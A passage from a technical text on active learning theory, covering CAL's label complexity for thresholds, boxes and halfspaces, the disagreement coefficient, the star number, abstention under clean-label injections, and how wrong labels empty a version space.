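CAL takes a random point from the region instead, and its expected number of requests has an exact formula. Suppose the target labels $a$ points with 1 and $b$ points with 0. CAL requests a point with label 1 only if it is larger than every point with label 1 that came before it. In a random order, the $t$-th of these points is the largest so far with probability $1/t$. The same reasoning applies to the points with label 0, so the expected number of requests is

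$$\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1a\right) + \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1b\right).$$

| Points | Binary search, worst case | CAL on average, labels split evenly | CAL on average, all labels 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 27.4 | 14.4 |

For large $n$, CAL makes at most about 1.39 times as many requests on average as binary search. This bound depends on the points arriving in random order. If all labels are 1 and the points come in increasing order, each new point is in the region of disagreement, and CAL requests all $n$ labels.

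### Inference by bounding box

The same argument works in higher dimensions. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) studied pools of $n$ points in $d$-dimensional space with $k$ possible labels. Each label has a box, defined by a range of values for each coordinate, that contains exactly the points in the pool with that label. The boxes may overlap, but only where there are no points from the pool. On a line with two labels, the boxes are the two sides of a threshold.

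The bounding box of a set of points is the smallest box that contains them. Any box that contains the points also contains their bounding box, so if the points share a label, every pool point in the bounding box has that label too. For example, if $(1, 4)$ and $(5, 2)$ have the same label, then so does $(3, 3)$.

**Theorem.** *For every pool and every target, the expected number of requests CAL makes is at most*

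$$4kd \log\left(1 + \frac{n}{kd}\right).$$

To prove this, fix a label $y$ and let $n_y$ be the number of points that have it. Consider these points in the order CAL reaches them. CAL can request the label of the $t$-th point only if that point lies outside the bounding box of the previous $t - 1$. It then alone has the largest or smallest value of some coordinate among the first $t$ points. There are $d$ coordinates with two extremes each, so at most $2d$ of the $t$ points have this property.

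This is where the random order matters. Whichever $t$ points come first, each is equally likely to be the last of them, so CAL requests the $t$-th point with probability at most $2d/t$. The expected number of requests for label $y$ is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n_y} \min\left(1, \frac{2d}{t}\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{n_y} \frac{4d}{2d + t} \le 4d \ln\left(1 + \frac{n_y}{2d}\right).$$

The last step compares the sum with an integral. Adding the bounds for all $k$ labels gives the largest total when every label has $n/k$ points, because the logarithm is concave. That total is $4kd \ln(1 + n/(2kd))$, which is slightly stronger than the theorem. $\square$

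With a million points, ten dimensions and three labels, CAL makes at most about 1,170 requests on average. This bound holds wherever the points lie, as long as the target doesn't depend on their random order.

Wiener and colleagues base their general analysis of CAL on version space compression sets, the smallest subsets of the labelled examples that preserve the version space. If CAL requests the $t$-th point, that point belongs to every compression set of the first $t$ points, since the version space would be larger without it. So if these sets have at most $s$ members, CAL requests the $t$-th point with probability at most $s/t$. The value of $s$ is 2 for thresholds and at most $2kd$ for boxes, because the extreme points of each label determine a box's version space.

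### Requests in batches

People who label data may prefer to work in batches. Black and colleagues also analysed a version of CAL that makes its requests in $r$ rounds and updates the version space only between rounds. If each batch is large enough compared with the previous one, the expected number of requests is at most

$$2rkd\left(\frac{n}{2kd}\right)^{1/r}.$$

In the example with a million points, this is about 15,500 requests for two rounds and 1,700 for fourteen. When the number of rounds is close to $\log_2(n/(2kd))$, each batch contains about as many new points as all the earlier batches combined, but the learner requests only about $2kd$ labels per batch because the earlier labels already determine the others.

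### Many thresholds in one pool

No learner can improve on CAL's bound for general boxes by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Black and colleagues build a pool that contains many independent threshold problems.

With two labels and an even number of dimensions $d$, the coordinates can be divided into $d/2$ pairs. For each pair $j$ and each $t$ from 1 to $m$, there is a point with the values $(m + 1 - t, t)$ in that pair and 0 in every other coordinate. (This shifts the original construction slightly.) Each pair has its own threshold $\tau_j$, halfway between two consecutive whole numbers. Pair $j$'s point for $t$ has label 0 if $t < \tau_j$ and 1 if $t > \tau_j$.

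Two boxes produce these labels. In pair $j$, the box for label 0 limits the second coordinate to values from 0 to $\tau_j$, and the box for label 1 limits the first coordinate to values from 0 to $m + 1 - \tau_j$. The other coordinate in each box can range from 0 to $m + 1$. Both boxes allow zeros in every pair, so a point's label depends only on the threshold of its own pair. The boxes overlap near the origin, but no point in the pool lies in the overlap.

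In four dimensions with $m = 7$, the pool has 14 points and contains two copies of the eight thresholds. A label in one copy gives no information about the other. There are 64 possible labellings, so a learner needs six requests in the worst case, three for each copy.

With $k$ labels, shifted copies of this pool give $kd/4$ threshold problems with about $4n/(kd)$ points each. Each problem needs on the order of $\log(n/(kd))$ requests, even if the learner makes random choices. The total is therefore of order $kd \log(n/(kd))$, the same as CAL's upper bound.

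### Some requests remove more concepts than others

CAL treats all points in the region of disagreement alike. Cohn and colleagues noted that labelling a point near the region's edge may remove very few concepts. Dasgupta calls CAL "mellow" for this reason and contrasts it with "aggressive" learners, which look for highly informative points.

The difference can be large when the boxes must be disjoint. Two disjoint boxes have separate ranges in at least one coordinate, so a single cut on that coordinate separates them. In an example by Black and colleagues, the points lie along the coordinate axes. With 100 axes and points at distances 1 to 100 along each, the pool has 10,000 points. If there are two labels, every possible cut separates the outer part of one axis from all the other points.

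Suppose all the labels are 1. CAL requests the label of every point that is farther out than all earlier points on its axis. This happens about 5.19 times per axis on average, so CAL requests at least 519 labels on average.

A learner that chooses its points can request the label of the outermost point on each axis. If these 100 labels agree, the points' bounding box contains the whole pool, and the learner is finished. Otherwise, exactly one label differs, and binary search finds where the labels on that axis change with at most seven more requests, for a total of at most 107.

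To see why the outermost points are better, suppose the learner has seen label 1 on two axes, so the only possible exceptions are on the outer part of a single axis. On an axis with no labels yet, label 1 at the innermost point rules out one labelling, while label 1 at the outermost point rules out 100. CAL treats the two points the same when deciding whether to request a label.

On some pools for halfspaces, CAL can use exponentially more labels than necessary. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) describes a pool on which $d$ labels are enough, while CAL uses at least $(2^d + d)/(2d + 3)$ labels with probability at least $1/e$. For $d = 20$, this is 20 labels compared with more than 24,000.

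The most informative points may also be rare. Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, adapt an example with points on two circles, one with very low probability. The labels on the rare circle change at two opposite points, which binary search finds quickly. These points show where to look on the common circle. To reach error $\varepsilon$, a learner that seeks informative points needs on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels if the pool is large enough to contain the rare points. CAL needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ however large the pool is.

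### Using the majority vote to choose requests

A more careful version of the halving algorithm uses the majority vote to choose which labels to request. Black and colleagues call it Halving++ and credit it to Moshkov (1982) and Hegedüs (1995). Its bound depends on the extended teaching dimension $E$. This is the smallest number such that, for every function $h$ on the pool, including functions outside the class, there is a set of at most $E$ points where at most one concept in the class agrees with $h$ on all of them.

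The bound comes from the following argument for two labels. Let $h$ be the majority vote of the version space $V$, and take such a set of points for $h$. The learner requests their labels one at a time, always choosing the point where the largest number of remaining concepts disagree with $h$. If every answer agrees with $h$, at most one concept remains.

Suppose instead that the $i$-th answer is the first to contradict $h$. The survivors are the remaining concepts that disagree with $h$ at that point. Each of the earlier $i - 1$ answers removed a separate group of concepts at least as large as this one, so at most $|V|/i$ concepts survive. At most $|V|/2$ survive in any case, because $h$ is the majority vote. A contradiction that takes more requests to find is therefore guaranteed to leave a smaller fraction of the concepts. This reduces the total from order $E \log |C|$ to order

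$$\frac{E \log |C|}{\log E}.$$

For $k$ labels, one request answers all the yes-or-no questions of the form "does this point have label $y$?", so the same argument applies. For boxes, $E$ is at most $2kd$, because the extreme points of each label determine all the others.

Disjointness reduces the number of labellings. Any two disjoint boxes can be separated by one cut, and there are at most $2dn$ ways to choose the cut's coordinate, position and direction, so $k(k-1)/2$ such choices determine a labelling by $k$ disjoint boxes. For a fixed number of boxes, $\log |C|$ is of order $\log(dn)$, and Halving++ needs order $d \log n / \log d$ requests. With $n = d^2$, as in the example with points on the axes, Halving++ needs order $d$ requests, while CAL needs order $d \log d$.

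If the boxes may overlap, the available count of labellings is about $n^{2kd}$, and the bound for Halving++ is worse than CAL's. Disjointness also stops helping when the number of boxes $k$ is at least $2^d$. Black and colleagues show that CAL is then again optimal up to a constant factor, by placing separate threshold problems along the edges of a hypercube.

### Searching all coordinates at once

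A decision stump compares one coordinate with a cutoff and gives one label on each side. If the learner doesn't know which coordinate matters, it can run a binary search on each of the $d$ coordinates. This gives $d$ candidates, and the learner identifies the right one by requesting labels at points where they disagree. In total, it requests on the order of $d \log n$ labels.

*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to order $d + \log n$, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The algorithm sorts the points by each coordinate and searches all the resulting orders at once. In each order, the labels seen so far leave a window in which the change from 0 to 1 could occur. A point below the window in one order and above the window in another must have label 0 if the first order's coordinate determines the labels, and label 1 if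 the second's does. Requesting the point's label therefore rules out one of the two coordinates.

If the orders have no conflicts of this or similar kinds, the learner requests the labels of a well-chosen point and its neighbour. The answers rule out a coordinate, locate the only possible cutoff for a coordinate, or determine the labels of at least a third of the remaining points. Each step takes a bounded number of requests. The first two outcomes can happen at most $d$ times in total, and the third can happen only on the order of $\log n$ times.

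Black, Mazumdar and colleagues extend this to decision trees with $k$ leaves, each with its own label. The first cut in the tree divides the labels into two groups. If the learner knew the groups, it could find the cut with the stump algorithm, so it tries every possible division and repeats the process within each part. When a part should contain only one label, the learner checks this by requesting the labels of at most $2d$ extreme points, so that a wrong guess can't produce a wrong label. The learner makes at most $2^{O(k)}(d + \log n)$ requests in total, which is of order $d + \log n$ when $k$ is fixed.

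### When every label is needed

Sometimes choosing the requests carefully doesn't help. Take $n$ points and $n + 1$ concepts: the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each point $x$, the function $g_x$ that is 1 only at $x$. Suppose all the labels are 0. Until the learner requests the label of $x$, the concept $g_x$ is consistent with every answer, so the learner has to request all $n$ labels. Every point stays in the region of disagreement until the learner requests it, and each answer removes exactly one concept, whichever point the learner chooses.

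If the target is $g_x$, a learner that requests the points in random order needs $(n+1)/2$ requests on average. Yet an online learner that predicts 0 until it sees a label 1 makes at most one mistake on this class. The class is hard here because every label request counts, even when the learner would have predicted the label correctly.

Larger classes can contain this one. Dasgupta notes in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that when points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Halfspaces in the plane therefore also require all $n$ labels in the worst case. But if the target is equally likely to be any labelling that a line can produce, a learner needs only on the order of $\log n$ labels on average, because most targets have many points on both sides.

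A greedy learner always requests the label of the point that splits the version space most evenly. Dasgupta also shows that, when the target is drawn uniformly from a finite class $C$, this learner needs at most $4 \ln |C|$ times as many requests on average as the best strategy. It can need more than the best strategy because it looks only one request ahead. The concepts may form clusters that are each easy to search, but the learner may pass over the requests that identify the right cluster because they split the version space unevenly at first.

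For decision trees, the number of requests depends on whether different leaves can share a label. Black, Larsen and colleagues consider the points $(i, -i)$ in the plane and trees that give the label 1 only if the first coordinate is at least $j$ and the second is at least $-j$. Such a tree gives the label 1 to $(j, -j)$ alone, so confirming that every label is 0 requires requesting every point's label. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) uses points on a diagonal to show that the same problem occurs even when no path through the tree tests a coordinate twice. In these trees, the points with label 0 come from several leaves, and their bounding box can contain the single point with label 1. This can't happen if every leaf has its own label, and a few extreme points are then enough to confirm a label.

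## Halfspaces and random data: how fast disagreement shrinks

In the last section, the learner had to find the correct label of every point in a pool. If instances come at random from a distribution, a concept that is rarely wrong is often good enough. The number of labels the learner needs then depends on how much error is acceptable.

### Enough examples for every survivor

As the first section showed for finite classes, the probability that any concept with error above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ random examples is at most $|C|(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Since $1 - \varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, this is at most $|C|e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which is no more than $\delta$ as soon as

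$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|C| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With that many examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every surviving concept has error at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for any distribution, even one the learner doesn't know.

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* applies the bound to the $3^{30}+1$ conjunctions of 30 yes/no attributes. For an error of at most 5% with probability 99%, the bound is 752 examples, although there are over a billion possible instances. For the class of all functions of 30 attributes, the bound is about 14.9 billion examples, nearly fourteen times the number of instances.

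For infinite classes, the VC dimension $d$ takes the place of $\ln|C|$. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, recalls the classical result that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every survivor has error at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(d \ln\frac{n}{d} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

So about $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for error $\varepsilon$.

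### Accurate concepts that disagree everywhere

The region of disagreement can be large even when every surviving concept has a small error. This happens when the concepts are intervals on the line from 0 to 1, instances are uniformly distributed, and the target is the empty interval. After 1,000 examples, all labelled 0, the survivors are the empty interval and every interval that fits between two neighbouring sample points or beyond the outermost ones. The longest gap averages about 0.0075, so every survivor is very accurate. But each unseen point lies in some short surviving interval, which labels it 1, while the empty interval labels it 0. The region of disagreement is therefore everything except the 1,000 sample points and has probability 1.

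CAL, which requests a label only inside this region, would therefore request every label. It would not do so for thresholds, because their region of disagreement is a single gap. Each surviving concept in either class is wrong on a small set, but the sets for intervals can be spread over the whole line instead of overlapping heavily as they do for thresholds.

### The disagreement coefficient

The disagreement coefficient measures this spread. Let $B(c, r)$ be the set of concepts in $C$ with error at most $r$ when the target is $c$. The coefficient is

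$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(c,r)))}{r},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the instances. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it informally as the rate at which the region of disagreement collapses, relative to the distance from the target.

Suppose the target is a threshold at $a$ and the data are uniform on $[0,1]$. A threshold at $a'$ has error $|a - a'|$, so $B(c,r)$ contains the thresholds from $a - r$ to $a + r$. They disagree only between those two points, a region of probability at most $2r$, so the coefficient is at most 2. It is exactly 2 if $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small.

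For intervals, the coefficient depends on the target. If the target has width $w$ and $r < w$, every interval in $B(c,r)$ has both ends within $r$ of the target's ends, so the disagreement region has probability at most $4r$. Once $r$ exceeds $w$, $B(c,r)$ also contains short intervals far from the target, and the region can be the whole line. So the coefficient is at most the larger of 4 and $1/w$. For the empty interval, the coefficient is $1/\varepsilon$, which is why Jamieson lists the coefficient for intervals as infinite.

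The coefficient limits CAL's label requests by the following argument, which Jamieson gives in more detail. Suppose every concept in the version space $V$ has error at most $r$. Then $V \subseteq B(c,r)$, so the region of disagreement has probability at most $\theta r$. Now take a batch of random instances from this region, with their labels. By the sample bound, applied to the distribution inside the region, a batch of order

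$$\theta\left(d\ln(e\theta) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta'}\right)$$

leaves only concepts that are wrong on at most a fraction $1/(2\theta)$ of the region, except with probability $\delta'$. Outside the region these concepts make no mistakes, because the target is in $V$ and all of $V$ agrees there. Their error is therefore at most

$$\theta r \cdot \frac{1}{2\theta} = \frac{r}{2}.$$

Each batch halves the error, so about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ batches bring it down to $\varepsilon$. CAL also updates the version space within a batch, which can only reduce the number of label requests. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) presents CAL in such rounds and notes that, when the disagreement coefficient is finite, CAL's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is exponentially better than that of a learner that requests labels for randomly chosen examples.

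For a class of a million thresholds, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound for random labels is 18,421 examples. With $\theta = 2$, CAL needs at most 830 requests, in ten batches of up to 83. This is still far above the average given by the exact formula for thresholds in random order, which is about 19 requests among 18,421 distinct points if half of them have label 1. The argument using $\theta$ is useful because it covers classes with no such formula.

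CAL reduces the number of labels it requests but not the number of instances it inspects. When the region of disagreement has probability 0.001, it inspects about a thousand instances, on average, for each label it requests.

### Halfspaces through the origin

A halfspace through the origin in $d$ dimensions gives $x$ the label 1 if $\langle w, x\rangle \ge 0$, where the vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. These halfspaces have VC dimension $d$. Suppose the instances are uniform on the unit sphere. Two halfspaces whose vectors $w$ form an angle $\varphi$ disagree with probability $\varphi/\pi$, so $B(c,r)$ contains every halfspace within an angle $\pi r$ of the target. For every point within an angle $\pi r$ of the target's boundary, at least two halfspaces in $B(c,r)$ disagree on the label.

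In the plane, these points form two arcs, each of length $2\pi r$, on a circle of length $2\pi$. Their probability is $2r$, so the coefficient is 2, as for thresholds. In higher dimensions they form a band around the boundary, and most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. For large $d$ and small $r$, the band has probability about $r\sqrt{2\pi d}$, so the coefficient is about 25 when $d = 100$. Wiener and colleagues cite a general result that the coefficient is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of $\pi\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

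Wiener and colleagues also report that for halfspaces, including those that don't pass through the origin, $\theta(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ under any distribution with a density. How much more slowly depends on the distribution and the target, so this result gives no single bound on the number of labels.

### When a pool can replace invented points

A learner that can make membership queries, which ask for the labels of points it invents, does much better. It needs only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels to learn a halfspace under every distribution, up to factors logarithmic in $d$. A pool learner may ask only about points it has sampled. Sharma (2026) determined when this restriction matters in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*

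For halfspaces through the origin, only the direction of a point affects its label. Sharma places two conditions on the distribution of directions. It is hyperplane-null if every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero. It has symmetric full support if every nonempty open set of directions, together with its mirror image, has positive probability. When both conditions hold, a pool learner with unlimited unlabelled data needs at most on the order of

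$$d \log^3 d \,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

labels. The same bound holds for all such distributions and all targets, however large the disagreement coefficient.

The proof uses a different learner from CAL. It first draws a pool of about $d/\varepsilon$ unlabelled points, up to logarithmic factors. By the VC bound, any halfspace that labels the whole pool correctly probably has error at most $\varepsilon$, so the learner only has to find the pool's labels. A 2020 algorithm by Hopkins and colleagues does this with few queries about invented points. Sharma's learner replaces each invented point with a pool point in almost the same direction, or with one in almost the opposite direction, whose label it flips.

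The substitute's label can be wrong only if the invented point lies very close to the target's boundary. Because the distribution is hyperplane-null, the learner can use unlabelled data to find an angle so small that, with high probability, none of its original points lies within that angle of the unknown boundary. That angle determines how close a substitute has to be. Symmetric full support guarantees that the learner eventually finds a close enough substitute. Some answers near the boundary may still be wrong, so Sharma modified the algorithm to tolerate them, which adds a factor of $\log d$.

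The result extends to halfspaces that don't pass through the origin, because adding a constant coordinate turns them into halfspaces that do. The extended version covers every distribution with full support that gives probability zero to each hyperplane, including all nondegenerate Gaussians.

### When about $1/\varepsilon$ labels are necessary

Without symmetric full support, a pool can be nearly useless. Sharma's example uses points on a curve in three dimensions, $p_i = (t_i, t_i^2, 1)$ with $t_i = i/(m+1)$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$. For a small number $\gamma > 0$, consider the halfspace that gives $(u, v, 1)$ the label 1 when

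$$v - 2t_i u + t_i^2 - \gamma \ge 0.$$

At a point $(t, t^2, 1)$ on the curve, the left side is $(t - t_i)^2 - \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is smaller than the squared spacing of the $t_i$, this halfspace labels $p_i$ with 0 and every other $p_j$ with 1. There is one such halfspace for each $i$, and another halfspace labels all the points 1. As long as the learner sees only 1s, each label rules out only one of these halfspaces.

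An invented point off the curve is much more informative. The left side also equals $(t_i - u)^2 - (u^2 - v + \gamma)$, so by choosing $u$ and $v$, the learner can test whether $t_i$ lies in any interval and find $i$ by binary search. With $m = 1000$ and error at most $1/4000$, a pool learner needs at least 500 labels in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled data and full knowledge of the distribution, while a learner using membership queries needs at most 11. Sharma also shows that the distribution can have a smooth, symmetric density, so smoothness cannot replace symmetric full support.

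The hyperplane-null condition matters because, if a hyperplane has positive probability, an arbitrarily small tilt of a target along it can change labels there while leaving almost all other labels unchanged. Sharma constructs a four-dimensional distribution with full support on which this again forces a pool learner to use on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels on average for some target. Still, neither condition is always necessary, and many distributions that violate one of them are easy.

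### The cost in unlabelled examples

Sharma's label bound is the same for all distributions that meet the two conditions, but the number of unlabelled examples depends on the distribution because a substitute may be very rare. Even for the uniform distribution on the sphere, this method inspects a number of unlabelled examples exponential in $d$, while learners designed for that distribution need only $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

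No other method avoids the dependence on the distribution. Sharma proves that when $d \ge 3$, for every budget $U$ of unlabelled examples and every $\varepsilon \le 1/32$, some distribution satisfies both conditions but requires at least $1/(10\varepsilon)$ labels from any pool learner within the budget. This distribution puts almost all its probability near the points $p_i$ and their mirror images, and mixes in a Gaussian with weight $1/(100U)$. The Gaussian supplies directions that make good substitutes, but with probability at least 0.99 none of its points is among the first $U$ examples. In that case, each point the learner sees can rule out only one alternative.

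This distribution depends on the budget and on $\varepsilon$, so the result doesn't show that there is a single distribution for which no finite pool is enough. But a 2024 lower bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues implies that, for Gaussian data and halfspaces that needn't pass through the origin, learning with a number of labels logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ can require a pool exponentially large in $1/\varepsilon$.

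Some families of distributions do allow a fixed budget. Sharma considers distributions with mean zero and identity covariance whose density $f$ makes $f^{-1/p}$ convex on a convex support. Smaller values of $p$ allow heavier tails. For halfspaces through the mean in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, the worst cases are:

| Tails allowed | Disagreement coefficient | Labels needed with a fixed unlabelled budget |
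|---|---|---|
| $p > d+1$ | at most order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | polylogarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $d < p \le d+1$ | order $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)/d}$ | the same, up to logarithmic factors |
| $p \le d$ | order $1/\varepsilon$ | order $1/\varepsilon$ |

CAL achieves the polylogarithmic rate in the top row and the rate in the middle row. With an unlimited pool, the number of labels Sharma's other learner needs grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$ for all three rows.

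When $p \le d+1$, a very rare tail can pull the mean away from the bulk of the data. Halfspaces through the mean can then cut small caps off the bulk, which has room for about $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)/d}$ disjoint caps of probability $4\varepsilon$. As on the curve, each label tests at most one cap. In a symmetric distribution, the mean stays at the centre, and CAL's polylogarithmic bound extends to all $p > d$.

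### The star number

The points on the curve form a star. The star number of $C$ is the largest $s$ for which there are instances $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and concepts $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ in $C$ such that each $h_i$ with $i \ge 1$ differs from $h_0$ at $x_i$ and at no other listed instance. The star number is infinite if there is no largest $s$. Hanneke and Yang introduced it in 2015 to describe how many label requests an active learner needs under the worst distribution.

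Thresholds have star number 2, because the only labels that can change alone are the last 1 and the first 0. Halfspaces in the plane have infinite star number if their boundaries needn't pass through the origin, as the earlier example of points on a circle shows. If the boundaries must pass through the origin, Hanneke shows that the star number is only 2. In three dimensions it is infinite again, as the curve shows.

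A star also gives a large disagreement coefficient. If each of its $s$ instances has probability $1/s$ and the target is $h_0$, then every $h_i$ has error $1/s$, but together they disagree with $h_0$ on every instance in the star. The coefficient is therefore at least $s$ for small $\varepsilon$. Hanneke reports in the 2015 article that the largest coefficient over all distributions and targets equals the star number, as does the largest size of a version space compression set. After $n$ random examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the region of disagreement has probability at most on the order of $(s + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, where $s$ is the star number.

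The star number also matters for learners that don't choose which examples get labelled. For classes of finite VC dimension, Hanneke proved that the errors of all consistent learners have a common bound of order $1/n$ under every distribution exactly when the star number is finite. Otherwise the best such bound is of order $(\log n)/n$.

In 2024, Hanneke found that the star number is a VC dimension. For a fixed target $c$, the examples labelled by $c$ can produce a family of version spaces, each of which is a set of concepts. This family shatters a group of concepts if, for every subgroup, some version space contains all of that subgroup and no other member of the group. The VC dimension of the family is the star number when the centre $h_0$ is fixed at $c$, and the maximum over all targets in $C$ is the star number of the class.

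If $x_1, \dots, x_s$ is a star centred at $c$, then $h_j$ is the only concept among $h_1, \dots, h_s$ that is wrong at $x_j$, so labelling $x_j$ removes $h_j$ and keeps the rest. A learner can therefore keep exactly any chosen subgroup by labelling the instances $x_j$ of all the other concepts, which means the family shatters the group. Conversely, if the family shatters $h_1, \dots, h_k$, then for each $i$ some data set removes $h_i$ and keeps the rest. That data set must contain an instance $x_i$ where $h_i$ is wrong and all the others are right, and these instances form a star.

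When the target among the eight thresholds is $f_5$, the group consists of $f_4$ and $f_6$. Within this group, the example $(4,1)$ removes only $f_4$, and $(5,0)$ removes only $f_6$. The two examples together remove both concepts, and both remain if the learner has seen neither example.

### Mistake bounds and savings in labels

Hanneke also proved that an infinite class with two labels can't have both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension. For a finite class with star number $s$ and Littlestone dimension $L$,

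$$s \cdot L \ge \log_2 |C|.$$

The proof counts the label requests needed to identify the target exactly. The learner works like Halving++, but tests the SOA's current prediction function instead of the majority vote. The extended teaching dimension limits the number of requests per test, and Hanneke and Yang showed that it is at most $s$. Each test either leaves at most one concept or reveals a mistake by the SOA, which lowers the Littlestone dimension of the version space by at least one. After at most $L$ tests only the target is left, so $sL$ requests are enough. Since $sL$ answers of 0 or 1 can distinguish at most $2^{sL}$ concepts, $|C| \le 2^{sL}$. The same argument rules out infinite classes.

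| Class | Star number | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Eight thresholds | 2 | 3 |
| Thresholds on the real line | 2 | infinite |
| Functions with at most one 1, on $N \ge 2$ points | $N$ | 1 |
| Functions with at most one 1, on infinitely many points | infinite | 1 |
| All halfspaces in the plane | infinite | infinite |

An infinite class with a mistake bound against every adversary therefore cannot also allow large savings in labels under every distribution. Thresholds on the real line allow these savings but have no mistake bound, while the class of functions that equal 1 on at most one point has a mistake bound but does not allow the savings under every distribution. Hanneke draws the same conclusion for approximately differentially private learning, which limits how much any single example can influence the output, because it also requires finite Littlestone dimension.

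The star number describes the worst-case distribution, so a class with a mistake bound can still require fewer labels under a favourable one. For instance, if only ten points have positive probability, CAL never requests more than ten labels.

### Declining to predict

A learner can also use the region of disagreement to decide when to abstain. If it predicts only where all surviving concepts agree, it never makes a mistake as long as the data are realizable. It abstains on exactly the instances whose labels CAL would request. For random instances and a class with finite star number $s$, the $t$-th instance falls in the region with probability at most $s/t$, so the learner abstains at most about $s(1 + \ln T)$ times on average in $T$ rounds.

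In 2023, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues studied what happens when some of the instances aren't random. In each round, an adversary either lets a random instance through or inserts one of its own. The label is always correct, so the version space never becomes empty, but the learner isn't told which instances were random. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on random instances; abstentions on inserted instances don't count. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, points out that the learner can't compute its own error, because it never learns which abstentions count.

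If the star number is finite, inserted examples do not hurt the learner that abstains throughout the region of disagreement. Correctly labelled examples can only shrink that region, and the adversary must decide whether to insert an instance without having seen the random one. The logarithmic bound above therefore still applies to the random rounds.

With an infinite star number, the disagreement region may hardly shrink, as with intervals when every label is 0. The learner must then make some predictions inside the region, where the adversary may have placed the instance to cause a mistake. A learner that knows the distribution of the random instances can keep its expected total error to order $d^2 \log T$ for every class of VC dimension $d$.

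Without that knowledge, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves that the error can be of order $\sqrt{T}$ even for VC dimension 1. The instances are the nodes of a large tree, and each concept labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf 1 and all other nodes 0. Roughly, for $T = 10{,}000$, the adversary picks a random path and divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. Each block uses one node on the path, and its instances are drawn at random from that node's 100 children, only one of which is also on the path. The next block uses the next node down the path. The instances in one randomly chosen block come from the distribution, and the adversary inserts those in all the other blocks.

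Every block looks the same to the learner. If it abstains, it is penalised with probability 1/100, the chance that the instance is a genuine random one. If it predicts 0, it is wrong with probability about 1/100 until the right child appears, and in more than a third of the blocks that child never appears. Either way, the learner loses on the order of 1/100 per round, or 100 in total. A learner that knew the distribution could recognise the genuine block, predict 0 there until it saw a label 1, and abstain without penalty in all the others, making at most one mistake.

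For halfspaces in the plane, the same paper gives the first bound that doesn't require knowledge of the distribution, of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. For every three earlier examples, the learner scores how uncertain their labels would be if it had seen only the remaining data, then adds up the scores. It predicts inside the region of disagreement only if a mistake would lower the total by at least a fixed amount, which limits the number of mistakes. Leaving examples out also limits how many of the random ones an adversary can make uncertain, so few abstentions count against the learner. Blum and colleagues showed in 2021 that correctly labelled insertions can prevent a learner that cannot abstain from reliably learning halfspaces in the plane.

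## Preferences with errors: what a wrong label does to a version space

The guarantees for the halving algorithm, the SOA and CAL all require the target to stay in the version space. A single wrong label removes the target, and later examples can't bring it back.

### Silent loss and empty version spaces

Suppose the target among the eight thresholds is $f_5$, which labels 4 with 1 and 5 with 0, but someone mistakenly labels 4 with 0. The example $(4,0)$ leaves $f_1, \dots, f_4$, and the correct example $(3,1)$ then leaves only $f_4$. The learner has one consistent concept, as it would after a successful search, and cannot detect the error from these examples.

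The two thresholds $f_4$ and $f_5$ differ only at 4, so $f_4$ also fits the correct label of every other point, and only a correct label for 4 can reveal the error. The example $(4,1)$ removes $f_4$ and leaves the version space empty. CAL would never request that label, because it requests labels only where consistent concepts disagree.

An empty version space proves that the data are unrealizable. It doesn't show which label is wrong, and all the labels may be right if the target is outside the class. In the example, deleting either $(4,0)$ or $(4,1)$ makes the data realizable again. If the version space is nonempty, some concept in the class fits the data, but that concept need not be the target.

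Silent failures can be common. Suppose the learner gets one label for each of the seven points, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. At most one threshold can fit all seven labels.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only $f_5$ fits | 47.8% |
| No threshold fits | 40.2% |
| Only a wrong threshold fits | 11.9% |

So when some threshold fits, it is wrong about a fifth of the time. Errors are harder to detect when the class is larger. If the class contains every possible labelling of the points, the version space becomes empty only when two copies of an instance have different labels.

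### Cutting a space of reward functions

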